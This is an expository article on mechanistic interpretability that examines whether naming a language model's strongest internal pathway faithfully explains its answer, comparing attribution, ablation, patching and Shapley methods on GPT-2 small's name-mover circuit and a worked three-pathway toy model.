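# Explaining a Language Model's Answer by Its Strongest Internal Pathway

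## What it means to name a model's strongest pathway

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text by scoring every word that could come next. Many parts of the network contribute to these scores, and usually several of them raise the score of the same word. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to explain the model's answers by finding out which parts did what. Such an explanation has to leave out most of the network, because a list of every part with any influence would include nearly the whole network. One way to choose what to include is to name the part, or the chain of parts, that contributed most. The strongest-pathway standard is the view that an explanation chosen this way is faithful, i.e. that it correctly represents how the model arrived at its answer. Researchers mostly rely on this standard without stating it.

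### How a transformer forms an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, its embedding. A stack of layers then works on these lists. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described the stack in a way that much later work has adopted. Each layer computes something from the list it receives and adds the result to that list instead of replacing it. The running sum is called the residual stream, and at any depth it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

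Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. The attention part consists of several heads. A head gives every token up to the current one a weight, gathers information mostly from the tokens with high weights, and adds a transformed version of it to the sum at the current token, called the residual stream. The heads of one layer run in parallel and their outputs add up, so a researcher can treat each head as a separate contributor. The MLP is a block of neurons that works on each token separately, so only attention heads carry information from one token to another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines a component as anything that adds its output to the residual stream, such as an attention head, an MLP layer, or even one neuron.

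After the last layer, the model rescales the final sum (normalisation) and multiplies it by a fixed matrix. This gives one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

Because the residual stream is a sum, the scores nearly are too. If $C_i$ is the output of component $i$ at the last token, the final residual stream is $r = \sum_i C_i$. Normalisation is not linear, but for a given input one can approximate it by something that is, and the logit of token $t$ then becomes

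$$\ell_t \approx \sum_i w_t \cdot C_i + b_t ,$$

where $w_t$ is the direction in the stream that raises the score of $t$, and $b_t$ is a constant. The term $w_t \cdot C_i$ is the direct effect of component $i$: what the component itself writes towards the answer. So there is a real ledger behind the word "contribution", with one entry per component. It balances only as long as the normalisation factor stays put. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, derive the same kind of sum by fixing that factor at its value in the original run, and in reality the factor can shift when someone alters a component.

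### Mary, John and the drink

A much-studied example comes from GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given the text "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) use this sentence in *Conditional Co-Ablation* to illustrate indirect object identification, a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The text introduces two people and repeats the name of the one who is giving, and the correct continuation is the other person's name.

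Wang and colleagues scored the model by its logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A logit difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", since $e^{3.56} \approx 35$. The right name still got a probability of only 49% on average, so much of the remaining probability went to words other than the two names. The logit difference does not reflect those words, or any component that raises both names' logits equally, such as one whose output only marks the next word as a name.

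The researchers worked backwards from the logits and found 26 attention heads that do most of the task, in roughly three steps. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Name mover heads then copy the remaining name into the output. The three name movers are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero). When the researchers simulated a name mover with its full attention on a name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two further heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of the correct name. Other heads in the model can do the same job as the name movers.

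Such a set of heads is a circuit. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes the network as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges, and defines a circuit as a subgraph that causes the model to perform a specific task. "Pathway" is a looser term for either a single component, such as head 9.9, or a connected chain or group, such as the route from the duplicate token heads through the S-inhibition heads to the name movers.

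The S-inhibition heads raise a difficulty for the ledger. The answer depends on them, but they work by changing the attention weights of the name movers, and they are not among the few late heads that write strongly towards "Mary" themselves. McGrath and colleagues handle this with a distinction from causal inference. Let $Y(\mathrm{do}(Z=z'))$ stand for the output $Y$ when a researcher forces component $Z$ to take the value $z'$ instead of its normal value $z$. The total effect of the change is

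$$\mathrm{TE} = Y(\mathrm{do}(Z=z')) - Y(\mathrm{do}(Z=z)),$$

and here every later component is free to react. For the direct effect one takes the same difference while all other components keep their original values, so that only the entry of $Z$ in the ledger changes. The two can come apart completely. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, describes late attention heads in Gemma, one of Google's open models, with a direct effect of zero. Ablating them, i.e. replacing their outputs, still moves the score, because they act through MLP layers further on. (The vocabulary varies between papers, which is a nuisance: Mueller uses "indirect effect" for the whole change that follows such an intervention.)

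### An exact statement of the standard

Fix a division of the model into candidate pathways $\mathcal{P}$, a measure of contribution $m$, and a set of inputs $D$. The strongest pathway is

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \; m(p; D).$$

An explanation that names pathway $q$ is faithful by this standard if and only if $q = p^{*}$.

This wording is reconstructed from what researchers do. For example, *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) traces how one of several competing mechanisms becomes dominant in the final prediction, and the standard turns that idea into a test. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) converts circuits into the kind of statements a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The version for human overseers begins with the "dominant layer band" (early, middle or late). A filing in that form relies on the standard even if nobody states it.

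The closest thing to an explicit version of naming a strongest pathway comes from consumer credit, though it concerns input data instead of internal pathways. A US lender that turns down an applicant must state the "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) analyses a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for finding these reasons. The procedure groups the applicant's data into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve. It then divides the difference in score among the factors. Each factor's share is the average change in score when that factor switches from its reference value to the applicant's, taken over all the orders in which the factors could switch. The notice to the applicant names the factors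 with the largest shares. These are defined only once someone has chosen the grouping, the reference profile and the method of dividing the score.

Likewise, the claim that head 9.9 is the strongest pathway behind a network's answer "Mary" is neither true nor false as it stands.

Which pathway counts as the strongest depends partly on what it is compared with. If the candidates are single heads, head 9.9 is compared with heads such as 9.6 and 10.0. If they are whole layers, its output is combined with that of 9.6, which is in the same layer. If they are functional groups, it is counted as one of the name movers. Overlapping candidates cause a worse problem. If any group of components can be a candidate, then on an additive measure the group of all components with a positive contribution always ranks first, and naming it explains almost nothing. A usable set of candidates therefore has to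 exclude those that contain one another.

Which pathway counts as strongest also depends on the measure. Ranking by direct effect favours the name movers and passes over the S-inhibition heads, which could rank higher by total effect. Definitions of direct effect also differ, since Wang and colleagues include influence that runs through MLP layers and McGrath and colleagues do not. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 have some of the strongest direct effects on the logit difference, but they lower it, so ranking heads by the size of their effect alone could explain the answer "Mary" by a head that worked against it. The standard therefore makes sense only if "contribution" means contribution towards the answer the model gave.

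The claim that a head is the strongest may be about one sentence or about an average over thousands. The head that is strongest on average may not necessarily be strongest for the sentence about Mary and John, so someone who wants to know why the model gave that particular answer needs the result for that sentence.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a form of accuracy, that accuracy can be assessed only against a definite claim, and that the claim behind an explanation is often unclear. They are discussing explanations in terms of input features, but the point also applies to circuits. Mahale needs eight entries to specify a single circuit analysis, including the method of ablation, the evaluation metric, the prompt variant and how fine-grained the resulting claim is. Several of these would fall under "measure" here, so $m$ stands for several choices at once.

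### Reports by researchers and reasons by models

The standard can be applied to a researcher's explanation or to the model's own. A researcher may report that the name mover heads produced "Mary". This report already names components, so it can be checked by measuring the rival pathways and comparing them. A chatbot justifying its choice of "Mary" might instead write that John is the one giving, so the drink must go to somebody else. That sentence mentions no heads, so anyone applying the standard must first decide which pathway it describes, and that decision is open to dispute.

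*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a competing standard for written reasons, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. To test this, an observer sees the model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a similar question, once with the explanation and once without it. An explanation could pass this test without identifying any pathway.

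### Largest, more than half, and enough alone

A model's strongest pathway is the one that contributes more to its answer than any other single pathway. This doesn't imply that it contributes more than all the others combined, or that it could produce the answer by itself.

Suppose the contributions $c_1, \dots, c_n$ add up to a total $c$. Pathway $k$ is the strongest if $c_k$ exceeds every other $c_j$, but it contributes a majority only if $c_k > c/2$. With ten pathways of nearly equal size, the strongest may contribute little more than a tenth of the total. Something similar happens in large models. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studies how a model's earlier "Yes" or "No" shifts its answer to a later question. The experiment ranked attention heads by their estimated contribution to this shift, then copied the outputs of the top ten from a conversation with "Yes" into one with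 "No". In models of 70 to 72 billion parameters, those ten heads together carried only 0.28 to 0.40 of the shift. The ranking did identify important heads, since ten random heads never carried more than 0.10 in any model. But the strongest head's share was only part of the top ten's total, which was itself less than half.

In the three smallest instruction-tuned models, the same procedure gave shares of 1.06 to 1.44, more than the entire shift. This is possible because the remaining heads pushed in the opposite direction, so knocking out the top ten made the shift negative. When contributions have both signs, a share above half doesn't show that a pathway is the strongest, because two pathways can each exceed half of the total.

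*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) gives another example of a strongest pathway that is not solely responsible for a model's answer. It explains which pronoun a model chooses by a mixture of three mechanisms, of which recency and stereotype carry most of the signal. In one of the models, Qwen-7B, the stereotype mechanism is dominant, so an explanation that named it would meet the standard for that model. That explanation would leave out recency, though, and the mixture predicted behaviour less well without recency in nearly all the models.

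Being enough alone is another separate property, which a pathway has if the model still gives the answer after a researcher ablates everything else. Wang and colleagues describe an imaginary model with two identical circuits running in parallel, where the output is right if either succeeds. Each circuit is enough alone, but neither is the strongest. The real GPT-2 small is closer to the opposite case, in which the strongest pathway is not enough alone. A name mover head may have the largest direct effect on "Mary", but it depends on a signal from the S-inhibition heads to select which name to copy. When the researchers disrupted that signal, the name movers shifted attention from "Mary" to "John".

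Wang and colleagues call a circuit "faithful" if it performs the task about as well as the full model when average values replace the heads outside it. This is closer to sufficiency than to the strongest-pathway standard. Their circuit kept 87% of the logit difference on that test, but the test left all the MLP layers running. Removing any one MLP after the first did little harm, while removing all of them left the model unable to do the task. The circuit's 26 heads are therefore enough only with most of the rest of the network still in place.

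## How a pathway's contribution is measured

Researchers commonly measure a component's contribution to an answer in about half a dozen ways. Nearly all of them compare the model's normal run with an altered one. They differ in what the researcher alters and in whether the rest of the model can change in response. The effects of these choices are easiest to see in a model small enough to work out by hand.

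### A model with three pathways

Suppose a model has three pathways, A, B and C, and each adds a number to the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. On the input in question, A writes 2.0 and C writes 1.0. B is a backup pathway, which reads A's output and writes

$$B = \max(0,\; 1.8 - A).$$

Because A outputs 2.0, B outputs zero, and the total output is $M = A + B + C = 3.0$. Removing a pathway here means setting its output to zero. If A is removed, B outputs 1.8, which makes up for most of the loss.

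The formulas below use the logit difference as the score $M$. Researchers also use the probability of the right answer, or whether the model gets it right, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most when the scores disagree, mainly because components' contributions to it add up. A head that always lowers the repeated name's logit by 1 always contributes 1 to $M$, regardless of what the other components do. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 40 percentage points or by 1, depending on where it started. All-or-nothing scores such as accuracy are even worse for dividing credit among components. Removing any one of A, B and C leaves $M$ well above zero, so the model still gives the right answer a higher logit than the wrong one, and the contribution of each, measured by accuracy, is zero.

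### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution applies the ledger of direct effects to the difference between two answers. The contribution of component $i$ is

$$\mathrm{DLA}_i = (w_{\text{right}} - w_{\text{wrong}}) \cdot C_i ,$$

with the normalisation factor held fixed. A gets 2.0, C gets 1.0 and B gets 0, so A is the strongest pathway. The values add up to the output of 3.0, and one run of the model gives all of them.

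Direct logit attribution gives no credit to components that affect the answer only through other components. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points out that this excludes everything that happens before the last token, because the model predicts the next word from the stream at the last token alone. The duplicate token heads act at the second "John", several words before the end, so this ranking leaves them out however much the answer depends on them. Direct logit attribution also ignores backups, so A would get 2.0 even if B did not exist.

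### Ablation

Ablation gives a component's total effect, here with the sign turned so that a positive number means the component helped. If $\tilde{c}$ is the output that the researcher substitutes, the contribution is

$$\Delta_i = M(x) - M\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(C_i \leftarrow \tilde{c})\big).$$

Removing A lets B rise to 1.8, so the output falls by only 0.2, to 2.8. Removing C lowers the output by 1.0, because nothing compensates for it. Removing B doesn't change the output. By this measure C is the strongest pathway, five times as strong as A. Removing A and B together lowers the output by 2.0, which can't be predicted from the separate drops of 0.2 and 0.

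The substitute can be zero, the component's average output over many inputs, or its output on some other input (resample ablation). Zero is the simplest choice, but later layers have learned to work with the outputs a component normally produces, which may not include zero. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, repeat a warning from earlier work that zero ablation can break a model even when the component was unimportant. An average is usually closer to a normal output, although the component may never produce that exact output either. Resample ablation avoids this problem for the component itself because the model did compute the substitute, but the result then depends on which other input the researcher drew.

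Some of the distortion comes from normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its size. If an ablation shrinks the stream, every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, and examined the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Resample ablation enlarged the remaining contributions on about 91% of these tokens, mean ablation on 99% and zero ablation on all of them. For a head in the last attention layer, they found that zero ablation could even raise the correct token's logit when the head's direct effect had been to increase it.

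### Activation patching in two directions

Ablating a component by replacing its output with zeros, or with its output on unrelated text, removes everything the original output carried, including information that the text is English or that the next word should be a name. Activation patching is more selective because the researcher chooses two prompts that differ in one respect and copies a component's output from one run into the other.

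Take the sentence about Mary and John as the clean prompt, $x$. For the corrupted prompt, $x'$, change the second "John" to "Alice". No name is repeated any more, and the model should rate "Mary" and "John" about equally. The researcher can now patch in either direction. Noising puts the corrupted output into the clean run, and denoising puts the clean output into the corrupted run:

$$N_i = M(x) - M\big(x \mid C_i \leftarrow C_i(x')\big), \qquad D_i = M\big(x' \mid C_i \leftarrow C_i(x)\big) - M(x').$$

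$N_i$ is how much of the preference for "Mary" is lost when only component $i$ has the wrong information, and $D_i$ is how much returns when only component $i$ has the right information. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these techniques for non-experts, describes one patch as taking three runs, one on each of the two prompts and one with the patch in place. Researchers repeat this across layers, token positions and many pairs of prompts.

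A patch can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these shows where the model handles the two politicians. But a component that only marks the answer as a country does the same on both prompts, so it scores zero even if the model could not answer without it. Similarly, if the corrupted prompt in the Mary and John example makes Mary the giver, both prompts repeat a name, and a head that only registers the repetition would be left out of the ranking.

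That second pair of prompts can also make denoising results misleading. Suppose $M$ is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. A patch that only damages the model, so that it no longer prefers either name, raises $M$ from −3 to 0, which looks like restoring half of the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at the two logits separately as well.

### Why the two directions disagree

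Noising shows which components are necessary, and denoising shows which are sufficient. Suppose two heads feed a neuron in an OR arrangement, so that the neuron makes "Mary" more likely if either head delivers its signal. Noising either head alone has no effect because the other still delivers its signal, so both heads get a contribution of zero, even though the answer would fail if both were noised. Denoising finds both heads, because restoring either one in the corrupted run is enough to switch the neuron on.

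Now suppose the neuron activates only when it receives both signals (an AND arrangement). Noising either head switches the neuron off, so noising detects both heads. Denoising one head doesn't switch the neuron back on, because the other head is still corrupted, so denoising misses both.

Denoising also favours components that come late in a chain. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises "Prize". Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words matter, but denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean output already includes the results of the earlier steps. A researcher who ranks pathways by denoising may therefore name the last step and leave out the steps that produced its input.

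In the three-pathway example, A and B together write the larger of A's output and 1.8, which is close to an OR arrangement. Noising with zeros is the ablation described above, and it gives C a score of 1.0, A 0.2 and B 0. For denoising, the researcher starts with a run in which all three are held at zero, then lets one pathway work at a time. A adds 2.0, B adds 1.8 (because A is still off) and C adds 1.0. So C ranks first when noising and last when denoising.

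This depends on holding B at zero in the starting run. Otherwise, B would already write 1.8 in that run, and restoring A would add only 0.2. Both directions of patching can therefore miss a backup that reacts to another pathway's failure, while denoising does detect two pathways that simply run in parallel.

### AND, OR and additive gates in GPT-2 small

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used the disagreement between noising and denoising to sort the connections in a circuit into three kinds of "gate", defined by how several sending components act on one receiver. In an AND gate the receiver has its effect only if all the senders are intact, in an OR gate one intact sender is enough, and in an ADDER gate each sender adds its own share.

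They first built the gates into a one-layer model with two heads that each write the number 1. If $s$ is the sum of what the heads write, then $\max(0, s-1)$ is an AND gate, which gives 1 when both heads are on and 0 otherwise. An OR gate is $1 - \max(0, 1-s)$, which gives 1 when at least one head is on and 0 otherwise. For the ADDER gate, one head writes 1.5 instead of 1, and the output is the sum, 2.5.

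They ran circuit-discovery algorithms on GPT-2 small for the indirect object task, once with noising and once with denoising, and kept about the same number of connections each time. They classed a connection as AND if it appeared only with noising, OR if it appeared only with denoising, and ADDER if it appeared with both. They then removed one or two connections into the same receiver and measured how much of the receiver's effect on the output remained, using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

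| Gate | Both connections intact | One removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.00 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0.00 |

Part of this pattern follows from the sorting, since a connection tends to be put in the OR group only if removing it alone does little. But the sorting did not require the AND and OR effects to be so close to all or nothing. If one direction keeps many more connections than the other, the sorting also puts the surplus ADDER connections in the wrong group. Other gates may exist, such as one that responds to either input but not to both, and comparing the two directions would not reveal them.

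The OR gates almost always joined components with the same function. For example, several induction heads (heads that detect repeated text) fed one S-inhibition head. The AND gates mostly joined components with different functions. The ADDER gates contributed most to the output, and the three name mover heads combined additively. This helps in naming a strongest pathway, because purely additive contributions are the same in both directions of patching. This is also why C gets 1.0 by every measure in the three-pathway example.

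Most circuit-discovery algorithms use only noising, so they lose information at OR gates. Some remove connections one at a time. If two connections are redundant, removing the first has no effect, so the algorithm discards it. The second then becomes indispensable and is kept. Which connection survives depends on the order of the search or, in algorithms that learn which connections to keep, on the starting values. An explanation that calls the surviving connection the stronger pathway would therefore be making an arbitrary choice.

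Chen and colleagues instead combined noising and denoising, which at most doubles the computation. To test how complete the resulting circuits were, they removed each circuit and measured what the model could still do without it. With a gradient-based algorithm and circuits of 100 connections, GPT-2 small still solved 74% of the sentences after they removed the circuit found by noising alone, but only 51% after they removed the one found by combining both methods. With a second algorithm, the figures were 73% and 63%.

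### Path patching

Ordinary patching changes a component's output for every later component at once. In path patching, the researcher changes it for one receiver only, while all others still get the original:

$$P_{u \to v} = M(x) - M\big(x \mid \text{what } v \text{ receives from } u \leftarrow C_u(x')\big).$$

The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes this method as an extension of patching from the network's components to the edges between them. The method shows how much a component contributes through a particular route.

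A has two routes in the three-pathway example, one straight to the output and one through B. Cutting the first, while B still receives the full 2.0 from A, leaves only C and costs 2.0. Cutting the second makes B write 1.8 on top of an intact A, so the output rises to 4.8 and the contribution of this route is −1.8. The two add up to 0.2, the cost of removing A. Path patching therefore explains why direct logit attribution and ablation rank A so differently. (In a real model the routes rarely add up so neatly.)

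Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching for distinguishing two structures that look identical under ordinary patching. In one, a component affects the output only through a second component. In the other, the first component affects the output directly, and the second reads from it to boost or dampen the signal. An explanation that names a chain of components needs evidence from path patching, since components can each score highly without being connected. Path patching shows only that a route matters, so the researcher needs further experiments to find out what information travels along it.

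The number of routes is the main obstacle. GPT-2 small has 156 attention heads and MLP layers combined, but Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 connections in it, and measuring each one takes a separate run.

### Attribution patching

Even single components can be too numerous. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron outputs in Chinchilla 70B, a model from Google DeepMind, if each neuron counts separately at each token. Attribution patching estimates the effect of noising for all of them at once by using the gradient, i.e. the rate at which the score changes when a component's output changes slightly. The estimate multiplies this rate by the difference between the clean and the corrupted output:

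$$\hat{N}_i = \big(C_i(x) - C_i(x')\big)^{\top} \, \frac{\partial M}{\partial C_i}\bigg|_{x}.$$

If the corrupted output is zero, this becomes the gradient times the activation. For A the gradient is 1, since a slight change in A leaves B at zero, so A's estimate is 2.0, higher than C's 1.0. The real effect of removing A is 0.2. The estimate is ten times too high because B starts to write only once A falls below 1.8, and the gradient at 2.0 doesn't reflect that.

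In a case of saturation, a component sits on a flat part of its response curve in the clean run and on a steep part in the corrupted one, so the slope at the clean point is a poor estimate of how much the response changes between the two runs. Kramár and colleagues found that saturation often hides important inputs to attention heads, because attention weights barely respond to small changes when they are near 0 or 1. They recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network, which takes less compute than two extra runs.

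The other failure they describe is cancellation, which can happen when a component's direct effect is large and positive and its effect through later components is almost as large and negative. A small error in estimating either effect can then bring the estimated total to zero. For two of the neurons that attribution patching missed most badly, the direct effects were 5 and 12 times the total effects. To catch these cases, the researchers repeat the estimate with the gradient blocked at one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the results. They call attribution patching with both corrections AtP\*.

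Kramár and colleagues worry much less about estimates that are too high, because they treat the ranking as a shortlist and check the top candidates with real patching. That check would lower A from 2.0 to 0.2 and leave C in first place. But it only replaces the gradient estimate with a noising result, and they acknowledge that patching gives less weight to a component when later ones, acting as backups, compensate for its loss.

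This definition of contribution also ignores the sign of the effect, so anyone applying the strongest-pathway standard has to restore it. The sign matters when averaging over many prompts too. If a head raises $M$ by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, its average effect is 0, but the average size of its effect is 1. The literature uses "contribution" for both numbers.

### Integrated gradients

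Another way to deal with saturation is to take the gradient at several points between the two prompts. Hanna and colleagues do this for connections, in a method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). Let $e$ and $e'$ be the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and $z_v$ the input of the receiver $v$. The estimate for the connection from $u$ to $v$ is

$$\hat{P}_{u \to v} = \big(C_u(x) - C_u(x')\big)^{\top} \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial M\big(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\big)}{\partial z_v}.$$

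With $m = 1$ this is plain edge attribution patching (EAP), and Hanna and colleagues use $m = 5$. Suppose the blending raises A from 0 to 2.0 in five equal steps, reaching 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. At the first four values, B is active and falls by as much as A rises, so the gradient along the route through B is −1. At the last value, the gradient is 0. The average gradient is −0.8, which multiplied by 2.0 gives −1.6 for the route through B. Plain EAP gives 0 for this route, and path patching gave −1.8. Adding the 2.0 from the direct route gives A a total of 0.4, so C is again the strongest pathway.

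The researchers built circuits for six tasks in GPT-2 small and tested how well each circuit did its task when they corrupted everything outside it. EAP-IG did at least as well as plain EAP on all six. On subject-verb agreement ("the keys on the cabinet *are*"), plain EAP's circuits were useless until they had 1,000 connections, partly because it gave too low a score to the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP layer. EAP-IG still did much worse than real patching on the indirect object task. EAP-IG also relies on inputs partway between two prompts, which don't correspond to any sentence, so the model may behave unusually on them.

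### Shapley values

All the measures so far change one component or connection at a time while the rest of the model starts out either intact or corrupted. Shapley values, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, avoid choosing between these starting points. They share out the score among pathways as the lending procedure from Wells Fargo does among an applicant's data, here by averaging over all the orders in which a researcher could switch the pathways on:

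$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \Big[ v\big(S_{\pi,i} \cup \{i\}\big) - v\big(S_{\pi,i}\big) \Big].$$

Here $\pi$ runs over the orders, $S_{\pi,i}$ is the set of pathways that come before $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score with only the pathways in $S$ switched on. Three pathways have six orders:

| Order of adding | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| A, C, B | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
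| B, A, C | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| C, A, B | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Average | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

A has the highest value by a small margin, and the values add up to the output of 3.0. Whichever of A and B comes first gets most of the credit for their joint effect, and each comes first in half of the orders. The values are a compromise between denoising, where a pathway works alone, and noising, where only that pathway is missing.

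B gets 0.9 for what it would have done without A, although it wrote nothing in the run that produced the answer. That credit may be reasonable when the goal is to learn what the model's ability depends on, but it is odd to report it as part of how the model arrived at this particular answer. Many of the orders also require running the model with most of its pathways off, which is far from its normal state, so the problem of unnatural activations returns in a stronger form.

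### What the measures cost

The measures need very different numbers of runs for $n$ components and one pair of prompts. A backward run is the extra computation that produces the gradients.

| Measure | Runs needed | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | 1 forward | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Zero ablation, one at a time | $n + 1$ forward | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Denoising, all three held at zero first | $n + 2$ forward | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
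| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 6 forward, 5 backward | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Shapley values | $2^n$ forward | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for most purposes. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets, so researchers have to sample them. Kramár and colleagues tested a related shortcut. They noised random sets of components, including each component with probability $p$, and compared the average damage from sets that contained a given component with the average damage from sets that did not. The estimate is right on average if components do not interact, and in a simple model of interactions they found an error proportional to $p$. In their tests on the Pythia models, attribution patching found the most important components with less compute, though they still recommend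 using random sets to check that it has not missed a large contribution.

In the three-pathway example, $p$ determines which pathway is strongest. When A is in the set, B is also missing with probability $p$, and the effect of losing A is then 2.0 instead of 0.2. The estimate for A is therefore $0.2 + 1.8p$, while C stays at 1.0. C is the strongest pathway when $p$ is below about 0.44, and A is the strongest above that.

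## The case for naming only the strongest pathway

The best argument for the strongest-pathway standard is that every explanation a person can use leaves out most of the causes, so leaving causes out can't by itself make an explanation unfaithful. Measuring every contribution in a model such as GPT-2 small produces a long list of numbers. Someone who read the whole list would know how each part affected the logit difference, but would hardly understand better why the model chose "Mary".

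### Selection in ordinary explanations

Philosophers have made the same point about everyday events. In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis describes a car crash caused jointly by an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner. Each of these has its own causes, going back at least to the birth of the driver's grandmother. Lewis argues that explaining the crash means giving some information about this causal history. Nobody could give all of it, so every answer to a why-question is partial. Schweder (1999), in *Causal explanation and explanatory selection*, observes that everyday explanations often mention a single factor even though several were responsible.

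A defender of the standard can therefore separate a false account of how an answer came about from a true account that omits something. "Head 9.9 contributed most to 'Mary'" may be incomplete, but if the measurement is right it isn't false. (Some people defend a model's written reasoning in the same way, as incomplete without being unfaithful.)

Lewis's view supports selecting a cause in general more than it supports selecting the largest one. He thinks that people who name different causes of the crash disagree only about which cause is most salient for some inquiry. They may want the most remarkable cause, or the one that somebody could have remedied. An engineer who wants to change a model's behaviour may likewise care more about a small contribution that is easy to alter than about the largest one. Lewis also holds that more correct information is better, other things being equal, so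 being allowed to stop after one cause is not a reason to stop there.

Lewis's treatment of contrasts is more helpful to the defender. He visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford or Uppsala, because Monash University had invited him. He also liked places with good friends and good philosophy, but that was equally true of Oxford, so it doesn't explain why he chose Melbourne instead. The logit difference filters causes in much the same way, since anything that raises "Mary" and "John" equally cancels out. When someone asks why the model chose "Mary" rather than "John", the size of a contribution to that difference is a reasonable measure of salience. Two researchers can also check it without first agreeing on what the explanation is for.

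### One or two neurons behind a verdict

Naming a single pathway is most informative when a few components account for much of the model's answer. The clearest example comes from *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), in which Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu asked four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. They took about 1,200 facts from an existing collection and made a false partner for each by changing only the final attribute, such as replacing the right city with a wrong one. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs.

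The score for a true statement was the average logit of several spellings of "true" minus the average for "false". For a false statement it was the reverse. Let $E^0$ be the sum of these two margins in the normal model. The researchers then swapped a neuron's activation between the two statements, so that on the true statement it took the value it had on the false one, and vice versa. If the sum after the swap is $E^{\pi}$, the share they attribute to the neuron is

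$$\frac{E^0 - E^{\pi}}{E^0}.$$

In each model they found a "core" of one or two neurons in the MLP layers:

| Model | Neurons swapped (layer, number) | $E^0$ | $E^{\pi}$ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 18, 11065 | 7.78 | 3.67 | 52.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28, 2046 and 33, 4294 | 9.50 | 4.38 | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22, 13149 and 24, 14758 | 18.76 | 8.46 | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 20, 14286 and 19, 8228 | 11.59 | 5.03 | 56.6% |

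Llama-3-8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and changing one of them cut the margin by more than half. An explanation of the verdict that names this neuron is therefore informative.

But the percentages make the neurons' share look larger than it is, because a swap both removes evidence for the right verdict and adds evidence for the wrong one. Swapping every activation in the network would give each statement its partner's output. The sum of the margins would go from $E^0$ to $-E^0$, and the formula would give 200%. Measured against that complete reversal, the cores carry about 26 to 28%. Two components that did not interact could also each score above 50% on this scale, so a share above half doesn't prove that a neuron is the strongest.

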